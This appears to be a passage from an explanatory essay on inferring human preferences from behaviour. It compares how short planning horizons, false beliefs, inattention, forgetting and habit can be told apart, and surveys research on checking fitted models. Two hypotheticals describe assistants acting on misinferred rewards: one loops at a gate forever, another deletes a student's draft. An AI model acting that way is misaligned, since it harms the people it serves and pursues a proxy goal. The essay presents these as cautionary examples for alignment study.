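Moving the right-hand exit to within three steps makes the inference worse if the person can't see from the start that the exit is open, because they still go left. An observer choosing only between a short horizon and a low value would take each left turn as 9-to-1 evidence for the low value, and would soon be almost certain that the exit is worth 2.8. The test works well for separating those two explanations, but it gives a confident wrong answer when a third is true.

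An observer can distinguish a false belief from the other causes by giving the person the right piece of information. The observer could first point out that there is an exit on the right, which the person should already know, and then mention that it is open. If the person goes right only after the second remark, the cause was probably a false belief that the exit was closed. If the observer gave both facts at once, the observer couldn't tell whether the person had been mistaken about the exit or had overlooked it.

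In one example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. In another, a person takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have taken the wrong pill by mistake, or want its side effects, and an observer would infer quite different preferences from each explanation.

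A model that infers beliefs and preferences together can at least allow for such possibilities. For the walker who passed the closed noodle shop, Evans and colleagues' model produced two sorts of explanation. Either the walker was fairly sure that the shop was open and probably liked noodles a lot, or they knew it was closed and the walk was no evidence of how much they liked noodles.

### Narrow attention

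A person can also miss an exit well within their planning horizon because they aren't paying attention to it. No driver attends to every parked car and traffic cone. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models a driver who picks a few objects to think about and then plans perfectly as if the others weren't there. The driver tends to choose objects that matter for the plan and incurs a small penalty for each one. The driver may also be biased towards or against some kinds of object; for example, somebody who learned to drive in a warm place might tend to ignore ice.

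Banerjee and colleagues used a small grid as their test case, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and penalties of 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but a car that drives onto it has a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The researchers simulated 100 trips by a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice, then tested whether an observer who assumed the driver was fully attentive could explain the trips.

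That observer knew the true reward and could add one bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between two cones. It could also adjust the noise, the rate of random actions and the discount factor. None of the fitted combinations reproduced the behaviour. The original driver crossed the two icy patches between the cones about equally often, whereas the best-fitting substitute mostly crossed one of them, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

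This is good evidence that the usual adjustments can't always stand in for limited attention. Another reward function still might, since the observer was allowed only two kinds of bonus. A reward that could differ for every action in every state could fit far more behavior, but it would have little to do with what the driver wanted.

A fitted cut-off would instead wrongly describe the driver as unable to see ice a few cells ahead, although the same driver steers around a cone at that distance. An experimenter can tell a short horizon from narrow attention by keeping the distances fixed and changing what stands out. If someone in the corridor goes right as soon as the far door is painted orange, a three-step horizon was not the reason they had gone left. A drab door one step away also tests the difference, because a person with a short horizon should notice it, while someone with narrow attention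 may walk past it.

Biases in attention are hard to infer when they barely affect behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover those biases from 125 trips each. They recovered biases about cones and ice well, but biases about parked cars less well, because hitting a parked car is so bad that drivers attend to it whatever their bias. In a more realistic simulator with scenes from real roads, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover three biases about how other vehicles move. But all the drivers were simulated, and the observer knew what they wanted. Each driver also chose what to attend to only once, at the start of the trip, whereas a real driver would look around again.

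### Forgetting

Somebody who found the right exit last month may have forgotten it today. On any single trip, the resulting mistake looks the same as one caused by a short planning horizon. But a forgetful person is more likely to choose the correct exit soon after a visit than long after one, while the time since the last visit makes no difference to a person whose only problem is a short horizon.

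*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models forgetting in a walker moving through a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T holds the reward, so the walker should look at the object, remember it and go to the matching arm. At every step, each stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of being erased. The walker knows this and plans as well as possible around it.

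With perfect memory, the simulated walker takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the right place. When θ is 0.4, it stays to collect several sightings. This is sensible, since it has only a 22% chance of remembering a single sighting for three steps, but a 52% chance of remembering at least one of three. When θ is 0.7, the walker often forgets on the way and goes back to check. When θ is 1, it skips the room and picks an arm at random.

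The walker skips the room because it knows it would forget what it learned there. An observer who knew nothing about memory could mistake it for an update-myopic planner, which doesn't expect to learn from what it sees. When the walker goes back to look again, the same observer could mistake it for a planner that dithers because it keeps revising its plans.

Zhu and colleagues estimated θ from the walker's actions as they happened. Their average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and was below 0.01 after 100. Some values took longer to tell apart, such as 0.4 and 0.6 for one walker whose true value was 0.4. These results come from simulations in which the observer was given the maze, the goal and the way memories decay. They therefore show that forgetting leaves a recognizable trace, but not that it can yet be measured this well in people.

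A reminder is the natural test for forgetting, and it also helps the person being tested. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that could remind the walker of the object or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant mostly left walkers with good memories alone, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and told the most forgetful where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately. A reminder that has no effect therefore doesn't rule out severe forgetting.

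An observer without a model of memory may mistake the consequences of forgetting for a goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. A program might infer from this person's keystrokes that they want to reset passwords.

### Habit

A person who has turned left every day for years may do so today out of habit, without considering either exit. The most direct test is to make the left exit worthless and make sure the person knows it. An impatient person then goes right, because even a heavily discounted 10 is better than nothing. A person with a horizon of 3 has no preference. Someone acting from habit still goes left, at least for a while.

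Raising the stakes is a less reliable way to tell habit from discounting. If habit is modeled as a penalty for departing from a default, a large enough prize outweighs the penalty, so the person would switch just as a discounter does. A habit that involves no such weighing wouldn't respond to the prize until something interrupted it.

Habit and temptation can also be hard to separate. Peysakhovich mentions research suggesting that the automatic system learns from experienced rewards and doesn't plan. After a few doughnuts it has learned that they taste good, but the damage to a diet comes too late for it to learn from. A person guided by this system can eat a doughnut they will regret without being a hyperbolic discounter. A snack they have never tasted should tempt them little, but it would still tempt a hyperbolic discounter who knew it was delicious.

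### A real preference for the nearer exit

Sometimes the person goes left because they prefer left. The right exit may be worth only 2.8 to them, so they keep going left when the right exit moves closer, as assumed in the earlier test.

But the person may also care about the walk itself. Suppose each step is unpleasant enough to take 2 off an exit's value. The left exit is then worth 5 − 4 = 1 and the right exit 10 − 10 = 0, so they go left. If the right exit moves to within three steps, it becomes worth 10 − 6 = 4 and they go right, just as a person with a three-step horizon would. Raising the right exit's value to 100 would tell the two apart, because the person who dislikes walking would take five steps for 100 and the person with the short horizon would still go left. To distinguish dislike of walking from impatience, the observer could return the exit's value to 10 and install a moving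 walkway that carries people at walking speed. This removes the effort but not the wait, so the person who dislikes walking would go right and the impatient person would still go left.

An observer who mistakes a real preference for a short planning horizon attributes a mistake to the person that they didn't make, and an assistant that trusts this inference will keep taking them somewhere they don't want to go. The main evidence for a real preference is that the choice stays the same when other explanations are ruled out. For example, the person still goes left even though they know the right-hand exit exists and is open, have had time to think, and don't mind the distance.

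Even then, tests cannot identify the cause in some cases. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the risks, or may expect to relapse whatever he does. More tests of the same kind would only support the theory that he values smoking. People who doubt that theory do so because of what they know about addiction.

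Steinhardt and Evans mention the possibility of giving more weight to choices that people make after reflection, perhaps with expert advice or a trial period. Blurred foresight, false beliefs and forgetting should all affect such choices less. The approach assumes that a considered choice is closer to what the person really values, and it remains difficult to turn into a practical algorithm.

### Plans longer than the observer's window

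An observer can also misread a plan that continues after they stop watching. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could do better, but if it gets even a few details wrong, its accuracy may fall below 99%, and the observer will then prefer the model that leaves the goal out.

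This mistake is easy to make with real data because online services hold short records of many people, and even their long records cover only what people do online. A service may have a record of a student reading course notes every evening, but no record that they passed the exam and got an internship because of it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how a common method of reward learning produces the same error. People choose between two short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they compare only the rewards inside each clip. But a person may also care about where a clip ends, because some end states lead to more reward later. If each clip shows a single move from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the states together, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The reward learned for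 each state therefore includes what the person expects to gain from it later. The observer in an earlier example made a similar mistake by concluding that a far-sighted walker enjoyed walking to the right.

Marklund and colleagues give an example in which rewarding an assistant for useful intermediate steps is harmful. An agent moves between a waiting room worth 0, a gate worth −1 and a prize worth 20. The agent can reach the prize only through the gate. After collecting the prize, it returns to the waiting room, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1%.

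A full round takes 102 steps on average, so going round repeatedly earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 a step. Suppose the observer notices that people are pleased to reach the gate and gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1. Going round then appears to earn 21/102, or about 0.21 a step, while standing at the gate appears to earn 1 a step. An assistant that maximizes the inferred reward stays at the gate forever and actually earns −1 a step, the worst possible result.

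The danger is greatest when the goal is hard to return to and the means is easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this small example. They say real learned rewards are unlikely to be such a neat mixture of reward and value, but they expect the problem to arise more widely.

An observer can tell a means from an end by offering a way to reach the end without the means. The person who spent 99 days on a boring task will take a shortcut if they only wanted the goal, but will carry on if they enjoyed the work. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone chooses vegetables over ice cream. Someone who did so for their health should welcome a healthier ice cream, while someone who likes vegetables would probably rather have more vegetables.

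### Choosing a test

Several causes produce the same result on any one test, so an observer needs to combine tests. Giving the person information is often the easiest test to start with, and giving it in small pieces shows which piece made the difference. If the person's behavior doesn't change, varying the stakes and delays can narrow down the remaining causes. The order of the tests matters because once a person has been told about an option, the observer can no longer find out whether they would have noticed it.

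The table assumes that only one of these causes applies to each person, that the numbers are the same as above, and that people are told about new prizes but given no other help. Everyone in the table goes left in the original corridor.

| Cause | Right exit raised to 100 | Both exits two steps further away | Most useful further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 3, leaf value zero | Left | No preference | Move the right exit to within three steps: goes right |
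| Thinking costs too much | May go right | Usually left | Multiply both exits by ten: may start to check the right exit |
| Impatience (exponential) | Right | Left | Add other equal delays: the choice never changes |
| Temptation (hyperbolic) | Right | Right | Offer in advance to lock the left exit: accepts if sophisticated |
| Blurred foresight, prior of zero | Usually right | Usually right | Give practice or time to think: chooses more patiently, but doesn't want the lock |
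| Belief that the right exit is locked | Left | Left | Mention that it is open: goes right |
| Narrow attention | Left, unless the announcement draws attention to it | Left | Paint the right exit a bright colour: goes right |
| Forgetting | Left, unless the announcement is a reminder | Left | Vary the time since the last visit: goes right only after a short gap |
| Habit | Left at first, or right if the prize outweighs the habit | Left | Make the left exit worthless: still goes left for a while |
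| Right exit worth only 2.8 to them | Right, if the prize really is worth 100 to them | Left | Move the right exit closer and explain everything: still goes left |
| Dislike of walking | Right | Left, if they have to leave | Install a moving walkway: goes right |

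## Checking a fitted model when the list of human errors is incomplete

An observer can test only for causes of error they have thought of, and nobody can list every way people err. People have mixtures of biases, some of which psychologists haven't discovered yet. They also use rules of thumb that may not carry over from one task to another, so a list that works for driving may fail for chess.

Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. People often underestimate how long a job will take. An observer whose list of human errors includes hyperbolic discounting but not this tendency might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

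### What a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the harm in simulation, because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. They built eight kinds of faulty planner. Two were short-sighted, one because its planning horizon was cut off and the other because its discount factor was too small. An observer watched each planner in 20 small random tasks and tried to infer which of 64 reward functions the planner had.

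An observer who treats a systematically biased planner as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignores the planner's behaviour altogether. In the corridor example, suppose an observer thinks the right exit is equally likely to be worth 10, its true value, or 2.8. The short-sighted person then turns left once. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, that turn has a probability of 0.90 if the exit is worth 2.8 and 0.0067 if it is worth 10, so the observer's probability for the true value drops from 50% to 0.7%. The observer would have correctly sent the person right before seeing the turn, but would send them left afterwards.

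An observer with the correct model of how a person plans can learn more about preferences from a short-sighted person than from a perfect planner. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a perfect planner always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4. A planner with a horizon of 5 goes to a nearer reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth nothing. The observer can therefore learn whether the nearer reward has any value only from the short-sighted planner's route.

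The same thing happened in a simulation of a driver merging between two cars. There were four possible reward functions, so guessing would give the true one a probability of 25%. Watching a driver with a horizon of 7 left that probability at about 25%, because the driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward. With horizons of 5 and 3, the typical probability rose to about 44% and 50%, because drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. However, short-sighted choices mainly reveal nearby rewards and may reveal nothing about distant ones.

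In many of the random tasks, an observer who assumed the right kind of error but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Mistaking a planning cut-off for a small discount factor, or the reverse, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. These results are a good reason to include a rough planning limit when people probably have one, but they don't show that a short horizon is a safe default for someone whose problem is, say, forgetting.

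### When small modelling errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. However, the proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's behaviour matches the model except in tiny intervals around the actions that the observer happened to record.

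They also prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is the least amount by which the logarithm of an action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, and it must be above zero. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become attractive again as the reward rises further. Some simple tasks break this condition, such as Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, in which going up is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

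The formula is useful only if the model is close to the truth. If each trip in the corridor is treated as a single choice and the right exit is worth 10, the Boltzmann model predicts almost no left turns, so nine left turns in ten give a divergence of about 4.2. If the exit could be worth anything from 0 to 10, c is at most about 0.0067. The formula's upper limit on the error is then at least 35, which is too large to be informative on a scale from 0 to 10. The short-sighted person also breaks the condition, because their choice doesn't depend on the right exit's worth.

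Hong and colleagues treat short-sightedness as an error in the discount factor and show that D grows at most in proportion to that error. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward very wrong, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data. That assumption rules out the cancelling rewards that the theorem depends on.

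In their experiments, small modelling errors did lead to small errors in the reward. In the most realistic experiment, ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and they often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then moved the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation. As the model improved, so did the observer's estimate of where the pad was. But the pad's position was the only unknown, and the model improved by mixing in more of the players' own behaviour, so a researcher who adds one cause of error at a time has no guarantee of such steady progress.

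### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

If nobody can list every error, an observer might try to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tested this on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. They simulated an unbiased planner and five biased ones: a short horizon, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, and too much or too little confidence that a move will go as intended. Each of the six planners had versions with and without Boltzmann noise, making 12 demonstrators. The observer had 8,000 demonstrations from each.

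The learned planner was a neural network that turns a map and a reward function into a policy. Its structure resembles ten rounds of the recursion for Q-values, but training determines what each round computes.

Any reward can fit the demonstrations if the planner is unrestricted, so the observer still needed assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that each demonstrator plans in the same way on every grid. In one version, the observer knew the rewards for 7,000 demonstrations, used them to train the planner network, and then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the other version, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It first trained the planner network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

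The table shows the reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that an assistant would earn by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards. The last column uses an exact planning calculation that assumes near-optimal behaviour, and the others use the neural planner.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
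| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short horizon | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Short horizon with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either optimality or Boltzmann noise. For the short-sighted demonstrator, learning improved on assuming optimality only when noise was added. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality does well without noise because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows the observer where it is, and an assistant needs to know little else.

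The neural planner was a source of error. With optimal demonstrators, it earned about 11 points less than the exact planner, even when the observer correctly assumed optimality. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases. That is true for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner always did best. But across all 12 demonstrators taken together, both learning methods beat the exact planner, which earned less than 9% with two of the noisy ones.

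When Shah and colleagues skipped the training on perfect planners and learned the planner and the reward together from scratch, the assistant earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. Yet this version predicted actions best. After the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 62.8% of the short-sighted demonstrator's moves, while the exact planner predicted 20.4%. Several moves are often equally good, which limits how high any method can score. Training had probably produced a reward map that the planner could turn into the right moves, even though high numbers on the map did not mark good squares. Someone choosing between the two models by their predictions would have picked the one with the useless reward.

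### Predicting errors without identifying them

Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so a newer one might lose much less than 11 points. Researchers also have far more human data to train them on. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data cover 160 experiments, about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices, according to the preprint, *Centaur* (2024).

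Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than specialized psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. It typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialized models. Its training data included games with two slot machines but none with three, yet in a three-machine game it typically gave people's choices a probability of 66%, compared with 38% for a specialized model.

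A model like this could learn that the person in the corridor goes left nine times in ten. But it has no separate reward function, so it doesn't represent those turns as mistakes. Christiano's argument about accurate predictors describes this limitation. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well, but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

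### Checks on a model that fits

Comparing models with each other can't reveal that all of them are wrong. Suppose an observer has two explanations for the person's left turns. A short horizon predicts 90% right turns once the right exit is three steps away, and a low value predicts 10%. The observer moves the exit to that distance, and the person goes right on 12 of 20 trips. Each right turn favours the short horizon by 9 to 1 and each left turn counts against it by the same factor, so together the trips favour it by 9⁴, or about 6,600 to 1. But a person who went right 90% of the time would have only about one chance in 2,400 of doing so 12 times or fewer. The short horizon fits the data much better than the low value does, but it still fits poorly, so something is missing from the list.

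An observer should therefore first fit the model at some planning depths, then fix the reward and the planning limit and predict behaviour at other depths. Holding out random trips from the same layout is a much weaker test. If the model fails, the person may plan further in harder tasks, as players seemed to in Eluchans and colleagues' gem puzzles. The observer can then add a rule for how depth changes and test it on a third depth. Even if the model passes, the inferred reward may be wrong, as it was for the model that predicted best in Shah and colleagues' study.

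The next step is to compare the model with one trained only to imitate people, whose accuracy estimates how predictable they are. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, made this comparison for the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues studied. They trained 25 networks of different sizes on almost 10 million games from a phone app, until making the networks larger no longer helped. The largest predicted 41.7% of moves in new games, and it typically gave the move a player made about 35% more probability than the search model did. The search model had outperformed 22 alternatives in earlier work, so outperforming every listed alternative does not show that a model is complete.

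This benchmark needs a lot of data. A network trained on only a few hundred choices may predict badly, and matching it is then weak evidence for a planning model. When the network clearly predicts better, as it did in four-in-a-row, the planning model is missing some regularity in what people do. The comparison can't show whether that regularity comes from a preference or another kind of mistake.

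To find out what is missing, the observer can look for patterns in the remaining errors. Many of a model's errors come from random choices that no model could have predicted, so Kuperwajs and colleagues concentrated on positions where the network predicted the player's move and the search model didn't. These positions suggested accounting for players' habits in the opening, accounting for combinations of patterns that lead players to overlook moves, and adding new patterns for the search model to count. One extension, defensive weighting, closed about a tenth of the gap between the two models.

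In the corridor, the observer would ask when the eight unexpected left turns happened. If most of them followed a long gap between visits, forgetting is a good candidate explanation. Anyone who checks enough variables will find a pattern by chance, so the observer should test the explanation on new trips.

Clicks, eye movements and response times can show what a person considered before choosing. Suppose the observer hides the value of each exit under a card. A person who turns over the right-hand card, reads "10" and still goes left did not overlook the reward. If they never turn that card over, going left gives little evidence about how much they want the 10.

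Response times are harder to interpret because people tend to take longer when several choices are plausible, whether or not they are searching ahead. Binz and colleagues predicted nearly 4 million response times from how uncertain Centaur was about each choice. Their analysis accounted for 58% of the variation with Centaur's uncertainty and 38% with that of the specialized models. A match between response times and a planning model is therefore only weak evidence that people search as the model does. The evidence is stronger if, among choices that are equally hard to predict, people take longer when the model searches more.

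Finally, the observer can ask the person, but only after the other checks, because a question can give away information that would spoil them. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could stay wrong about what people want if they misunderstand the biases in how people report it. For example, someone who doesn't want to look careless may describe a habit as a preference. So the observer should treat an answer as more behaviour to explain, and ask about particular facts and choices before asking what the person values in general.

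### Acting when several models survive

Several explanations may still fit after all these checks, but an assistant does not always have to choose between them, because some actions work well under each one. Suppose the short-horizon and low-value explanations are equally likely. Always going right is worth 6.4 on average, and always going left is worth 5. But the assistant could walk the person two steps to the right and let them decide. From there, a short-sighted person sees the right exit and goes on to collect the 10, while a person who values that exit at 2.8 turns back and collects the 5. If nobody slips, this is worth 7.5 on average.

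The plan works only because walking doesn't lower the value of the trip. If each step lowered it by 2 points, a person who turned back would lose 8 points by walking four extra steps. The assistant should therefore also consider how badly an action could turn out under explanations that seem unlikely, and keep some probability for causes nobody has suggested. If every model fails the checks, the assistant may do better to rely on its prior beliefs, or to ask, than to act on the least bad model.

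The Boltzmann policy distribution, by Laidlaw and Dragan, is an option that names no cause. Instead of giving a probability to each action or plan, it gives one to each whole policy π:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the expected total reward from following π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person who makes a mistake once will probably make it again. In the earlier example of the walk to work, the observer would therefore predict route A on the fifth day, without having to know whether the reason is habit, limited thinking or something else.

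Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players no better than random guessing. The policy distribution started with no human data and adapted to each player within three minutes, yet it did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games in the same kitchen. Assistants trained with the policy distribution also worked better with a simulated human partner than those trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model.

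In these tests, the observer knew that the players wanted to deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the method to help with inferring unknown rewards, but left this to future work. The corridor example suggests that it would help only partly. Suppose the person always goes left, and the only possible policies are "always left" and "always right". Under the ordinary Boltzmann model with β = 1, one left turn gives odds of about 135 to 1 for a value of 2.8 over the true value of 10, and each further left turn multiplies those odds by 135. Under the policy distribution, the odds are also about 135 to 1 after the first left turn, but further left turns don't change them because they all come from the same policy. The observer is still wrong, but good evidence from another source could change their mind.

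### Explicit models and learned ones

An explicit planning model has a few parameters with definite meanings, such as a horizon or a cost of thinking. It can work with little data, and its predictions for a new layout follow from those parameters. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* argues that such parameters make an inference easier to trust and explain, because they correspond to processes that people can put into words. It also cautions that simple grid worlds, where much of this research takes place, offer limited insight into real environments. The main weakness of an explicit model is that it will treat an error it doesn't include as one that it does.

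Given enough data, a learned model can capture human errors that nobody has named. But no amount of data lets it separate the reward from the planner without further assumptions.

For inferring preferences, the evidence favours using an explicit model to estimate the reward and a learned model to find where the explicit one fails. If data are scarce, researchers may have to use the explicit model alone, and should then draw more cautious conclusions. If the goal is only to predict behaviour and data are plentiful, imitation is usually the better choice.

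Researchers have begun to automate the search for better explicit models. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes using large neural networks to write candidate models that people can read, and selecting them for simplicity as well as fit. Such a search could suggest causes of error that no psychologist has thought of. Someone would still have to decide whether a new term in a model describes a mistake or a preference.
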